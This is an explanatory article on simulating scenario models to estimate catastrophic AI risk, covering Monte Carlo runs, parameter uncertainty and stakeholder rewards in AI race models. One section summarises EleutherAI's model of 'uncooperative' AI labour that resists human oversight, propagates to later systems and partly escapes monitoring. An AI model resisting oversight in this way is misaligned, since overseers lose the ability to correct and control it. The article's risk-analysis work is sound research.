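# Simulating Scenarios Step by Step to Analyse Catastrophic Risk

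## What a scenario model is and how one run proceeds

A scenario model is a formal description of a possible future. It lists the actors who matter, what each can do, what each wants, and how the world changes in response. A computer can run the model from a starting point, one step at a time, until the history ends. Several parts of the model involve chance, so two runs usually produce different histories. Analysts therefore run it many times to see which endings occur, how often, and by what route. Physicists and military planners have used related methods since the mid-twentieth century. Analysts have only recently applied scenario models to catastrophic risk from advanced AI, where a common example is a race between companies to build the most capable system.

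### Risk and scenarios

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition of risk, which has three components: a scenario (what can happen), its likelihood, and its consequences. For example, a scenario might be that two AI developers cut their safety testing to beat each other to market, and one of them releases a system that nobody can control. To turn this scenario into a statement of risk, someone has to add a probability and an amount of harm.

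Touzet and colleagues make the same division in risk modelling. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps. They complain that most work on AI does one without the other. For instance, developers measure an AI model's capabilities, but a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate, since it doesn't specify a harm or a likelihood. In a simulation the two tasks are hard to separate, because each simulated history is a scenario, and the share of histories that end in a given way estimates the likelihood of that ending, provided the scenario model is right.

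### The parts of a model

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) contains a race simple enough to use as an illustration. In each round, two companies each pick Safe or Unsafe, and neither learns the other's pick until both have committed. Picking Safe has a cost. At the end, a company that finished ahead collects a prize but also faces a random draw that can wipe out its gains. The probability of losing them depends on how many rounds it picked Unsafe. A company that finished behind gets no share of the prize and faces no draw.

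The table defines the parts of a scenario model and gives an example of each from a race of this kind, with invented numbers.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State | Everything the model records about the world at one step | Each developer's progress, and its count of Unsafe rounds |
| Starting distribution | The probabilities behind a run's first state and its uncertain parameters | Even odds that developer A begins one step ahead of B or level with it |
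| Stakeholder | An actor whose choices change the state, or whom the state affects | A developer; the public, even if it never makes a move |
| Reward | A number for how good a state or action is for one stakeholder, by that stakeholder's own lights | A round's income minus the cost of safety work |
| Choice rule (or policy) | The rule that gives each available action a probability, given the state and the stakeholder's rewards | Unsafe with probability 0.6 when behind, otherwise 0.3 |
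| Transition rule | The rule that gives the next state, or its probabilities, from the present state and everyone's actions | Safe moves a developer one step forward and Unsafe two, with a 5 percent chance of an accident |
| Run | One complete simulated history, from a sampled starting state to an end point | A race that B wins in round nine |
| Ensemble | A collection of runs of the same model with different random draws | Ten thousand such races |
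| Harm measure | The analyst's own measure of how bad a run was | 1 if a catastrophe occurred, 0 if not |

Rewards and the harm measure are easy to confuse, but the analyst has to record them separately because a catastrophe that harms the public may not affect any company's reward. In the Safe-or-Unsafe game, carelessness can hurt only the careless company, and only if it finishes ahead. If the analyst looked only at rewards, a run that went well for both companies and badly for everyone else would count as a success.

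The choice rule is separate from the reward because a company may know what it wants and still choose badly or unpredictably. The rule describes how the company's wants lead to actions. One common rule, logit choice, makes actions with higher rewards more likely but not certain.

The state must include everything that the other rules refer to. For example, if the odds of the final draw depend on the number of Unsafe rounds, the state must include that number, because the odds can't be calculated from who is in front alone.

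### The loop

With the parts in place, the procedure is short:

1. Draw the starting state, and any uncertain parameters, from the starting distribution.
2. For every stakeholder who can act, work out the reward of each action open to it in the present state.
3. Turn those rewards into probabilities with the stakeholder's choice rule, and draw one action for each stakeholder.
4. Apply the transition rule to the state and the whole set of actions, and so obtain the next state.
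5. Check the end conditions, such as a catastrophe, a winner or a time limit. If none holds, go back to step 2.
6. Record the run: its states, its actions and its score on the harm measure.
7. Start again from step 1 until the ensemble is large enough.

In one run using the numbers in the table, the first draw puts developer A one step ahead. Because B is behind, its choice rule gives Unsafe a probability of 0.6, and the random draw selects Unsafe. A, which is ahead, picks Safe, which had a probability of 0.7. The transition rule moves A one step and B two. It also requires a draw to decide whether B's Unsafe choice causes an accident, and this time it does not. Round two therefore starts with the developers level, one Unsafe round on B's record, and no end condition met. Because A has lost its lead, it could later fall behind and then choose Unsafe with a probability of 0.6. B's choice in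 round one thus changes how A is likely to behave later, although neither company has a rule about imitating the other.

In symbols, write $s_t$ for the state at step $t$, $a_t^i$ for the action of stakeholder $i$ at that step, and $a_t$ for everyone's actions together. The sign $\sim$ reads "is a random draw from". Then

$$s_0 \sim p_0, \qquad a_t^i \sim \pi_i(\,\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim T(\,\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

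Here $p_0$ is the starting distribution, $\pi_i$ is stakeholder $i$'s choice rule, and $T$ is the transition rule. The rewards, $r_i(s,a)$, do their work inside $\pi_i$. Computer scientists know almost the same set of objects as a Markov game. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) defines one in order to train AI systems that play against each other, and gives a formula for the probability of a whole history. For a run that ends at step $L$, with $n$ stakeholders, it becomes

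$$\Pr(\text{run}) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{L-1}\Big[\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a_t^i\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The first round of the example has probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.20. The inner product assumes that, given the state, the stakeholders draw their actions independently. If two developers have privately agreed to go slowly, the state must include that agreement. Otherwise, both would go slowly only by chance, and the model would give that outcome too low a probability.

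Step 5 compounds small monthly risks into a large total. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a race model with three companies, takes its baseline from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, the decisive period at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, which is equivalent to a constant chance of about 7.4 percent a month. The paper also reports a lower case of 25 percent, or 1.6 percent a month. Few people could confidently say which monthly figure is nearer the truth, and the paper states that its numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates for real laboratories.

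### Why simulate at all

One reason to simulate the race, rather than only think about it, is that some failures arise from interaction. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, collect ways in which a group can go wrong even though each member looks acceptable on its own. AI systems that faithfully serve their owners can still come into conflict if the owners' interests diverge, and errors that are tolerable in one system can compound across a network. Because studying the members one by one will not reveal such failures, Hammond and colleagues call for more open-ended simulations and for studies of how well simulations match what happens when people deploy the systems.

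The other half of the difficulty is the number of possible histories. Three companies that each make one Safe-or-Unsafe choice a month for 18 months can produce 2⁵⁴ different sequences of choices, about 18 quadrillion, even without counting accidents or changes of government. A person reasoning unaided follows a handful of these, probably the ones that make good stories. A simulation also covers only some of them, but it samples them roughly in proportion to their probability under the model, so the common routes to disaster appear early and very rare ones may not appear at all.

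Analysts of advanced AI also have no record of past catastrophes to count, as a motor insurer counts crashes. Touzet and colleagues list the lack of historical data as one reason uncertainty about AI is so marked. Herman Kahn, a strategist who founded the Hudson Institute, faced the same problem with nuclear war. In *The Use of Scenarios* (1967), he recommended scenarios partly as artificial case histories that make up "to some degree" for the shortage of real ones.

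The qualification is warranted because ten thousand simulated races contain no observations of the world beyond what went into the model, and running more adds none. Kahn also denied that a scenario is a predictive device. That position was easier to maintain for a written story than for an ensemble, which produces percentages that look like forecasts.

Others can inspect a scenario model, which is an advantage over intuitive judgment. *Techniques of Systems Analysis* (Kahn and Mann, 1957) distinguishes intuitive judgment, which is as good or bad as the person who makes it, from "considered opinion", whose logic is explicit and usually quantitative. A critic of a scenario model can change one transition probability and run the model again, which is impossible with a hunch. But Kahn and Mann also warned that a considered opinion, at its worst, is an elaborate rationalisation of a view the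 analyst already held. They noticed that wartime analysts had done well on problems with known equipment and definite objectives, such as the spacing of ships in a convoy, while competent and honest people often did poorly on systems five to fifteen years ahead. Races to build advanced AI are much more like the second kind of problem.

### Where the parts come from

The loop combines techniques that were developed separately. The oldest is Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates a quantity by repeated random trials. In 1946 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, convalescing from an illness, wanted to know how often a game of Canfield solitaire can be won. After failing to calculate the answer, he wondered whether it would be more practical to lay out a hundred games and count the successes. Eckhardt (1987) recounts this and describes how John von Neumann, in a March 1947 letter to Los Alamos, proposed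 applying the idea to neutrons in a fission device. A punched card would record each neutron's position, velocity and time, along with the random values that determined its next event. Von Neumann estimated that the ENIAC, an early electronic computer, would take about five hours to follow 100 neutrons through 100 collisions each.

A Monte Carlo simulation of neutrons follows the same order as a scenario run. *The Beginning of the Monte Carlo Method* (Metropolis, 1987) describes how the first random draws set a neutron's starting position and speed, the next set the place and nature of its first collision, and so on to the end of its history. The process then begins again with another neutron. In the simplest version, the material the neutrons travel through doesn't move, whereas companies in a race change the conditions under which they race. Von Neumann's letter proposed a way to handle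 the corresponding case in physics: follow the neutrons for a short interval, compute how far they displace the material, and use the result as the basis for the next interval.

Unlike neutrons, the actors in some scenarios have aims. The framework for these scenarios is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Attia and Oliu-Barton's *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* describes how play proceeds. At each stage, the players see the current state and choose actions independently. Their choices determine each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. A player must therefore often choose between a good reward now and a better position later, as a developer does when deciding whether to delay a release. Shapley's model can also represent a catastrophe, because the game may stop after any stage with a probability that depends on the state and the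 players' actions.

Shapley's result concerned two players with exactly opposed interests. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts that Fink later extended the theory to many players whose interests may partly coincide. An AI race needs this extension because no developer gains from a disaster that ruins them all. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone, whereas a scenario model only needs some choice rule for each stakeholder, whether or not the rule is a good one, and simulates what follows. A scenario model may also have to drop the assumption that everyone sees the state, because real companies do not know exactly how far along their rivals are.

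In agent-based modelling, researchers play out simple rules to see what they produce. Around 1970 the economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of household on a checkerboard and let each one move if too few of its neighbours were of its own kind. Sharply separated districts formed even when every household would have been content in a mixed one. No household was aiming for this pattern, and someone reading the rules would not have guessed it. Analysts of AI races look for the same kind of outcome, in which the race speeds up even though every company would prefer a slower one.

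The last ingredient, scenario planning, owes much to Kahn. He used "scenario" to mean a fairly detailed hypothetical sequence of events that branches at critical choices. Kahn also worked on random sampling, and *Monte Carlo* (Kahn and Mann, 1957) explains how to get more precision from a given amount of it. Kahn and Mann planned a book with consecutive chapters on Monte Carlo, game theory and war gaming while at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. The scenarios for which Kahn became known were nevertheless written in prose.

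*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes a method close to the full procedure. It combines scenarios with Monte Carlo simulation, Markov chains (processes whose next state depends only on the present one) and copulas (which let several uncertain quantities rise and fall together). Perrier focuses mainly on how using AI shifts risk within a workflow, whereas the race models focus on rival companies.

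## Choosing and sampling the starting conditions

Every run begins with a draw from the starting distribution, so the analyst must decide which variables that draw covers. In a race between AI developers, the first state would normally include who leads and by how much, what each developer's systems can do, how good its safeguards are, which laws apply, and how far companies and governments trust one another. Some of this is public, but a rival's true progress or the strength of its safeguards may be unclear even to people in the industry.

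The draw also covers unknown numbers that stay the same while the state changes. One is the monthly chance that a careless developer causes a catastrophe. This number belongs to the transition rule and nobody knows its value, so the analyst draws it once, along with the first state, and holds it fixed until the run ends. With $\theta$ for all such parameters, the starting distribution becomes

$$p_0(s_0,\theta)=p(\theta)\,p(s_0\mid\theta).$$

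The last term lets the present state depend on the parameters. For example, if safety work is inherently slow, today's safeguards are probably weak, so samples should rarely combine slow safety work with excellent safeguards.

### Bad luck and dangerous worlds

A simulated race can end badly because the developers were unlucky, or because their world was dangerous to begin with. Helton and Davis (2000), in *Sampling-Based Methods for Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis*, call uncertainty due to chance stochastic or aleatory, and uncertainty due to lack of knowledge subjective or epistemic. Parameter uncertainty, which means not knowing the right values for a model's numbers, is a kind of epistemic uncertainty.

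In the three-company race model described earlier, a monthly risk of 1.6 percent gives an 18-month total of 25 percent, and a monthly risk of 7.4 percent gives 75 percent. An analyst who thinks the two equally likely gets 50 percent overall, but learning the true monthly figure would move the estimate 25 points up or down. The program should draw the monthly figure once per run. If it mistakenly draws a new one every month, the average of 4.5 percent applies throughout and the total rises to 56 percent.

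Nested sampling keeps the two kinds of uncertainty apart:

1. In the outer loop, draw a start, meaning a first state and a set of parameters.
2. In the inner loop, simulate $N$ runs from that same start, with fresh random draws for actions and accidents.
3. Record the share of those runs that end in catastrophe.
4. Repeat for $K$ different starts.

If $h_{ij}$ is 1 when run $j$ from start $i$ ends in catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the estimates are

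$$\hat p_i=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}h_{ij},\qquad \hat p=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\hat p_i.$$

$\hat p$ is the overall probability under the starting distribution, and the spread of the $\hat p_i$ shows how much that probability depends on things the analyst doesn't know. Nuclear engineers use the same design. The software in *An Integrated Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in High Temperature Gas Cooled Reactors* (2024) can combine the inner results into a "probability box", which gives upper and lower limits for the probability of each outcome.

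Nested sampling requires $K \times N$ runs. In *Unified Framework for Hybrid Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation* (2025), an engineering problem with only one unknown parameter took 201 outer values with 10,000 inner samples each, or about two million simulations. Using too few inner runs, however, exaggerates the differences between starts. With one run per start, every $\hat p_i$ is either 0 or 100 percent, so the starts seem to differ as much as possible. *Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators* (2022) shows that, for estimators of this type in general, more outer draws reduce the variance but not the bias, which depends only on the number of inner repetitions.

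Each outer draw takes a lot of computation, so analysts try to spread the draws well. Latin hypercube sampling divides each input's distribution into as many equally probable slices as there are draws, takes one value from each slice, and pairs the values of different inputs at random. A hundred ordinary random draws have a 37 percent chance of missing the worst 1 percent of an input, whereas a Latin hypercube sample of a hundred always includes one value from it. The method does not guarantee a draw in which two inputs are both in their worst 1 percent. According to *The use of latin hypercube sampling* (2012), it provided the framework for the uncertainty analysis in NUREG-1150, a large American study of reactor risk.

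Some risk models need no inner loop. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a method for estimating the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each draw sets every parameter, and a formula then gives the resulting risk exactly, so all the spread in the output reflects the experts' uncertainty. This works because the attack is a set of steps whose probabilities combine by a known rule. A model in which several stakeholders keep reacting to one another rarely has such a formula.

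The choice of simulation design can greatly change the estimated risk. Simon (1999), in *Two-Dimensional Monte Carlo Simulation and Beyond*, applied four methods to data from one polluted American site. The high-end estimates of risk ranged from 2 to 33 in 10,000. The lowest came from the only method that followed how the contamination changed over time.

### Where the distributions come from

Current data are the obvious source for starting conditions, but they seldom measure exactly what a model requires. In 2026, EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, modelled whether people keep control as AI does more of the work of building AI. One input was the share of that work that is currently "uncooperative", meaning that it resists human oversight and tends to pass that trait on to later systems. EleutherAI used figures published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to put observed misbehaviour at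 about 2.5 percent, then assumed that monitoring catches half of the total, which makes the true share 5 percent. With the most extreme plausible inputs, the same calculation gives anything from 1 to 67 percent. Estimates of how fast AI labour is growing also varied with the proxy used. Company revenue suggested a doubling time of about seven months, while computing power combined with better algorithms suggested three to three and a half months.

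Where data run out, analysts ask experts. The cyberattack method uses a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers as a group, then revise them privately, and the analyst combines the revised answers. For each quantity, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between the limits. The analyst fits a curve to these answers. For quantities other than probabilities the curve is a PERT distribution, whose mean is

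$$\mu=\frac{a+4m+b}{6},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the fitted limits and $m$ is the most likely value. A lead over a rival with limits of 1 and 15 months and a most likely value of 2 months would have a mean of 4 months.

Experts can also supply a distribution directly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An analyst could similarly ask experts to divide points among possible levels of quality for present safeguards.

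It is hard to establish how good such numbers are. In a test of the cyberattack method, a reviewer received twelve probabilities, three of which were deliberately false and came with false reasons, and objected to all three. This suggests that review can catch gross errors, but the test used only one reviewer, in a field with many past incidents to compare against. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents a set of applied cyber models in which the spread of the estimated risk grew almost uniformly as the assumed AI became more capable. Expert estimates were thus least certain for the systems that matter most to catastrophic risk. One risk model can also take up to a month of part-time work by people who know both AI and the danger in question.

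Analysts can also borrow a distribution from a comparable process. Perrier calls these "lookalike distributions" and gives two ways to build one. An analyst can take the known distribution for an older machine and add a small probability $\varepsilon$ of an extreme failure:

$$F_{\text{AI}}(t)=(1-\varepsilon)\,F_{\text{old}}(t)+\varepsilon\,F_{\text{extreme}}(t).$$

Here $F(t)$ is the probability that a task takes no longer than $t$, and $F_{\text{extreme}}$ has a heavy tail, so the probability of very long delays is not negligible. Alternatively, the analyst can assume that the AI behaves just like the process it replaces, refit the curve as data arrive, and test whether its shape still fits the data.

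Perrier's example is a delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. An AI picker cuts the typical picking time from 10 units to 8 but has a 2 percent chance of a drastic failure. When AI took over all three stages, the probability of a total time above 30 units fell from 17 to 5 percent, but the average of the worst 5 percent of cases rose from 50 to 63. In a second version, built on Markov chains, full automation also made the overall average worse. Perrier invented the inputs and gave them a heavy tail, which is why the results have one.

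For catastrophic risk, the part of the distribution that matters may be a guess, even if the borrowed part is sound. Later data will correct that guess only slowly. For example, a fault that occurs on average once in a thousand uses has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in the first thousand.

### Inputs that go wrong together

Good distributions for each input don't determine how likely particular values are to occur together. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the leading developer's safeguards are weak and a 20 percent chance that the regulator is too short-staffed to notice. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent.

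But both may have a common cause, such as a national rush to beat a foreign rival. Let the rush have a probability of 25 percent, and let each danger have a probability of 50 percent during a rush and 10 percent otherwise. Each danger still has an overall probability of 20 percent, since 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2. The probability of both is now

$$0.25\times0.5^2+0.75\times0.1^2=0.07.$$

Assuming independence misses three of those seven percentage points, although the correlation between the two dangers is only about 0.19.

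If the analyst knows nothing about the connection, the range is much wider. For any two events $E$ and $F$,

$$\max(0,\Pr(E)+\Pr(F)-1)\le\Pr(E\text{ and }F)\le\min(\Pr(E),\Pr(F)),$$

which here allows anything from 0 to 20 percent. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, works through a similar case with two quantities whose separate distributions are fully known. If they are independent, their product exceeds a danger level 6.5 percent of the time. If nobody knows how they depend on each other, the true figure could lie anywhere from 0 to 25 percent. Trying every possible correlation doesn't recover the whole range either, because correlation captures only one limited form of dependence.

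The best remedy is to put the common cause into the model, as the example does with the rush. Where nobody can name one, a copula can correlate the inputs. Perrier's simulation draws a set of correlated numbers between 0 and 1 and uses each as a percentile of its own input's distribution. The analyst must still choose the correlations. When inputs are expert estimates, the cyberattack method takes all the inputs for each draw from a single expert. An expert who expects many attackers may also expect skilled ones. Mixing answers from several experts would lose that connection and could produce a scenario that none of them believes in.

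### A present that is probably good

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) needed a starting state. It should probably be quite good, because people have spent a long time improving the world, and it should be very uncertain. Some of the uncertainty is about facts, and the rest exists because nobody has time to write a full description of the present, even where they could in principle.

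Their example is a square grid, 48 cells by 48, whose opposite edges join. Each cell is a possible state of the world. One cell, $S^+$, is what people want most, another is what they want least, and both locations are random. The starting state $S_0$ comes from two draws:

$$R\sim\text{Binomial}(n,p),\qquad S_0\sim\text{Uniform}\{s:d(s,S^+)\le R\}.$$

The first draw sets a radius equal to the number of heads in $n=48$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $p=0.2$, which averages 9.6. The second picks a cell uniformly at random from those within that many steps of the ideal. At a radius of 10, there are 221 such cells out of 2,304, so the start is in the best tenth of the grid. Its expected reward is about 0.41, on a scale where the best cell scores about 1 and the average cell 0. A smaller $p$ tends to place the start closer to the ideal, which represents a more fortunate present.

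Marklund and colleagues call the exact choice "quite arbitrary", and nobody can measure the distance between two real societies. The formula is still useful as a warning against treating every conceivable state as equally likely. In their other example, the building game Minecraft, a random arrangement of blocks would almost certainly contain no buildings, so an ensemble started from such states would already resemble the aftermath of the catastrophe it was meant to study.

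### An ensemble with uncertain parameters

Most of the uncertainty in EleutherAI's model, which David Johnston wrote with substantial help from AI, is in the parameters. The model has two pools of AI labour, cooperative and uncooperative, and equations that govern how each pool's share changes as AI labour grows. It has no stakeholders who make choices, unlike a race model, whose companies have rewards and choice rules. The main version has an outer loop but no inner one, because nothing happens by chance once a run has begun.

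For each run, the program draws seven parameters independently. One is leakage, the rate at which cooperative AI work accidentally produces uncooperative AI. Its central value is about 6 percent, and most draws fall between 0.6 and 22 percent. 18 percent of draws come from a tail that reaches 95 percent, which represents worlds where alignment is very hard. The program then discards any combination of parameters that implies an implausibly fast change in the amount of misbehaviour that monitoring currently catches. This filter restores a little of the dependence between parameters that independent draws leave out.

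With every parameter at its central value, the uncooperative share settles at about 25 percent of AI labour. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a summary for general readers, displays that figure prominently. It is the result of one central run, though readers could easily mistake it for the chance of losing control. The closest figure to a probability comes from the ensemble, where 35 percent of the sampled worlds stay below a "high-risk" line of 10 percent. EleutherAI says it chose that line somewhat arbitrarily.

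The main chart summarises 260 runs in two bands, one for runs that end below the line and one for runs that end above it. Each band spans the 7.5th to the 92.5th percentile of its group, with the median marked. Because EleutherAI sorted the runs by outcome before drawing the bands, some of the gap between them comes from the sorting.

Every run sets the initial uncooperative share at 5 percent, but changing it makes no difference in the long run because the path converges to the same level. The parameters decide the outcome in this model, whereas in a short race a one-step lead can alter everything that follows. EleutherAI also tried adding chance within the run by letting leakage and the growth of the uncooperative pool fluctuate. The share of worlds that stayed below the line fell from 35 percent to between 20 and 29 percent, depending on how large the swings were and how often extreme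 ones occurred. The runs without chance had somewhat overstated safety, because bad spells could do lasting damage and good ones added little safety.

### When nobody can defend the distribution

A critic can fairly object that nobody has a defensible probability distribution over states like these. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, accepts Monte Carlo analysis "given adequate supporting data and credible assumptions", and models of advanced AI have little supporting data. EleutherAI concedes that it had no strong reason for some of its central values.

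The same objection applies to spreading the probability evenly over a range. Ferson asks what we can conclude about the product of two numbers if one lies between 0.2 and 0.4, the other lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and nothing else is known. We can conclude only that the product lies between 0.06 and 0.2. Independent uniform draws produce a hump in the middle of this range, which makes the extremes look rare although the problem gives no reason to think they are. When Ferson put the question to a mailing list of risk analysts, almost a third of the 55 who replied wanted a probabilistic answer of this sort.

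A better reply is to sample widely and report results separately for each region of the starting space. The simulation then supplies $p_k$, the probability of catastrophe in region $k$, and each reader supplies a weight $w_k$ for how likely that region is:

$$p=\sum_k w_k\,p_k.$$

In the three-company race, the reported results would be 25 and 75 percent. A reader who thinks the lower figure is four times as likely as the higher one gets 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 75, or 35 percent, and a reader who doesn't want to choose weights can use the range. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) similarly treats results from a poorly calibrated simulator as bounds under stated assumptions, not as real-world frequencies. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* takes a simpler approach. One report summarises 10,000 samples, and another repeats the analysis with a more aggressive assumption about the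 computing power needed to automate all work.

EleutherAI also reports results by region. For example, halving leakage keeps the uncooperative share below 10 percent when everything else is at its central value. This result can be useful even to someone who doesn't know how likely such low leakage is.

This reply has limits, because analysts also choose how wide a range to sample. EleutherAI found that the central path would stay below the line if uncooperative AI reproduced about 30 percent less effectively than cooperative AI. The ensemble only samples disadvantages of up to 15 percent, so the 35 percent figure leaves out those safer worlds. The number of regions also grows quickly with the number of parameters. Splitting each of seven parameters into low, middle and high gives 2,187 regions, and 260 runs would leave at least 1,927 empty. In practice, analysts can break results down by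 only a few parameters, which they have to pick by sensitivity analysis. Sampling a wider range of parameter values also cannot add an actor that the model left out.

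## Giving each stakeholder a reward

Once a run has its starting state, the program needs a reward function $r_i(s,a)$ for each stakeholder, which scores the state $s$ and everyone's actions $a$ according to what that stakeholder values. A government's reward, for example, might depend on jobs and military strength.

Stakeholders rarely know what an action will lead to, so the program averages over the possible outcomes. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), a framework for decisions that affect several parties, the expected reward of action $a$ for actor $i$ in context $x$ is

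$$\sum_{o}P(o\mid x,a)\,q_i(x,a,o),$$

where $P$ is the probability of outcome $o$ and $q_i$ is how desirable actor $i$ finds it. It helps to keep these two factors apart, because two developers who disagree about racing may want the same things and differ only over the probability of an accident.

### One step and the whole future

A reward covers one step. The value of a state also counts everything that comes later, with each further step weighted less by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

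$$V_i(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_i(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

If $\gamma$ is 0, only the present step counts. The weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99, so this sum is a rough horizon in steps.

In the Safe-or-Unsafe race from *Humans Are More Diverse*, a company that picks Safe in a round earns 1.0 if its rival also picks Safe and 0.6 if the rival picks Unsafe. A company that picks Unsafe earns 2.4 or 2.0 respectively, which is 1.4 more whatever the rival does. The penalty for picking Unsafe comes only at the end of the race, after nine rounds on average, when a failed draw can wipe out the earnings from every round along with the prize.

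A simplified version with invented risks shows the effect of the horizon. Suppose the rival always picks Safe, the race has no fixed end, and each Unsafe choice has a 5 percent chance of causing an accident that permanently ends the company's income.

| Discount factor | Always Safe | Unsafe once, then Safe | Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 10.95 | 16.6 |
| 0.99 | 100.0 | 96.45 | 40.3 |

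The company does best by choosing Unsafe every round if its horizon is ten rounds, but choosing it even once is a mistake if the horizon is a hundred. The two choices break even when $0.05\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)=1.4$, which gives a discount factor of about 0.966, or a horizon of 29 rounds.

The analyst has to decide whether stakeholders compare rewards or values when they choose. Values are harder to compute because they depend on what everyone will do later. Patience does not always favour caution. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that face a risk of disaster whenever the best AI gets ahead of safety research. Patience favours slowing down if the risk keeps growing as the gap widens. If the risk is constant, patience does not change the conditions under which each kind of behaviour is stable, because the gains from racing also lie in the future.

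### Finding out what actors want

Actors' own statements are the easiest evidence to collect. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes many about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. An analyst could therefore assign their companies a high reward for winning the race. But companies also make such statements to influence policy. OpenAI, for example, has cited the race with China when arguing against rules on copyrighted material.

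Public statements also change. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development and Altman soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Their rewards may have stayed the same, since a person who most wants everyone to slow down can still prefer racing to slowing down alone. The analyst needs to know how actors rank combinations of actions, and public statements seldom cover all of them.

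Many rewards can fit the same past behaviour, even though behaviour seems like harder evidence. Computer scientists have long known this from inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer rewards from behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an extreme case in which every action earns the same reward. Any behaviour would then be optimal, so no record of behaviour could rule that reward out. For a more practical case from the table above, two companies might both pick Unsafe, one with a discount factor of 0.9 and a belief that the accident risk is 5 percent, the other with a discount factor of 0.99 and a belief that the risk is 1 percent. Convincing evidence that the risk is 5 percent would change only the second company's behaviour.

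Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for a standard kind of decision-maker whose choices are partly random, an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by watching the decision-maker pursue it under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. Nobody can rerun an AI race under different conditions to do this. The observer must also make the right assumption about how wants lead to choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how far real behaviour can depart from the assumed rule before the inferred reward is wrong.

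In experiments with people, the same behaviour can also fit more than one reward. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found, in an exploratory analysis, that players' choices depended on their position in the race and on what their opponent did. A player who takes risks when behind may want the prize or may simply hate losing.

Some modellers fit a reward to behaviour that they have assumed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* sets the strength of competition so that three racing labs each put half their computing power into capability research. This fixes only the product of two numbers, the prize's share of everything the labs could gain and how strongly the prize depends on arriving early. A large prize that depends weakly on arriving early therefore fits as well as a smaller one that depends strongly on it. The fit can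 fail, which partly tests the assumptions. If the decisive period lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of competition makes the labs put half their computing power into capability research.

Experts can help where there is no behaviour to study, but they are usually surveyed about probabilities, not about what governments value. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. It cites survey data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom 38 to 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster of that magnitude. The model also requires an estimate of how bad a government thinks the catastrophe would be, compared with losing the race. For this, the paper cites open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes, which suggest that concern has risen but don't provide a number.

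Modellers fill the remaining gaps with theory, often by assuming that companies maximise profit and states pursue survival and power. Fudenberg and Koh assume profit-maximising companies, for which a disaster means losing all future profits and nothing else. They point out that companies which also cared about losses to society would slow down more readily, so a modeller who assumes profit maximisation for convenience can push the results towards racing.

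### Divided actors, bystanders and shared losses

Even a perfect method of eliciting rewards would be hard to apply to an actor that doesn't have a single set of goals. Roussel and colleagues give the example of the United States, where a ruling party facing an election every four years may make decisions that conflict with the country's long-term interest. In their RAND model, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) avoid the problem by assuming that each country directs its companies.

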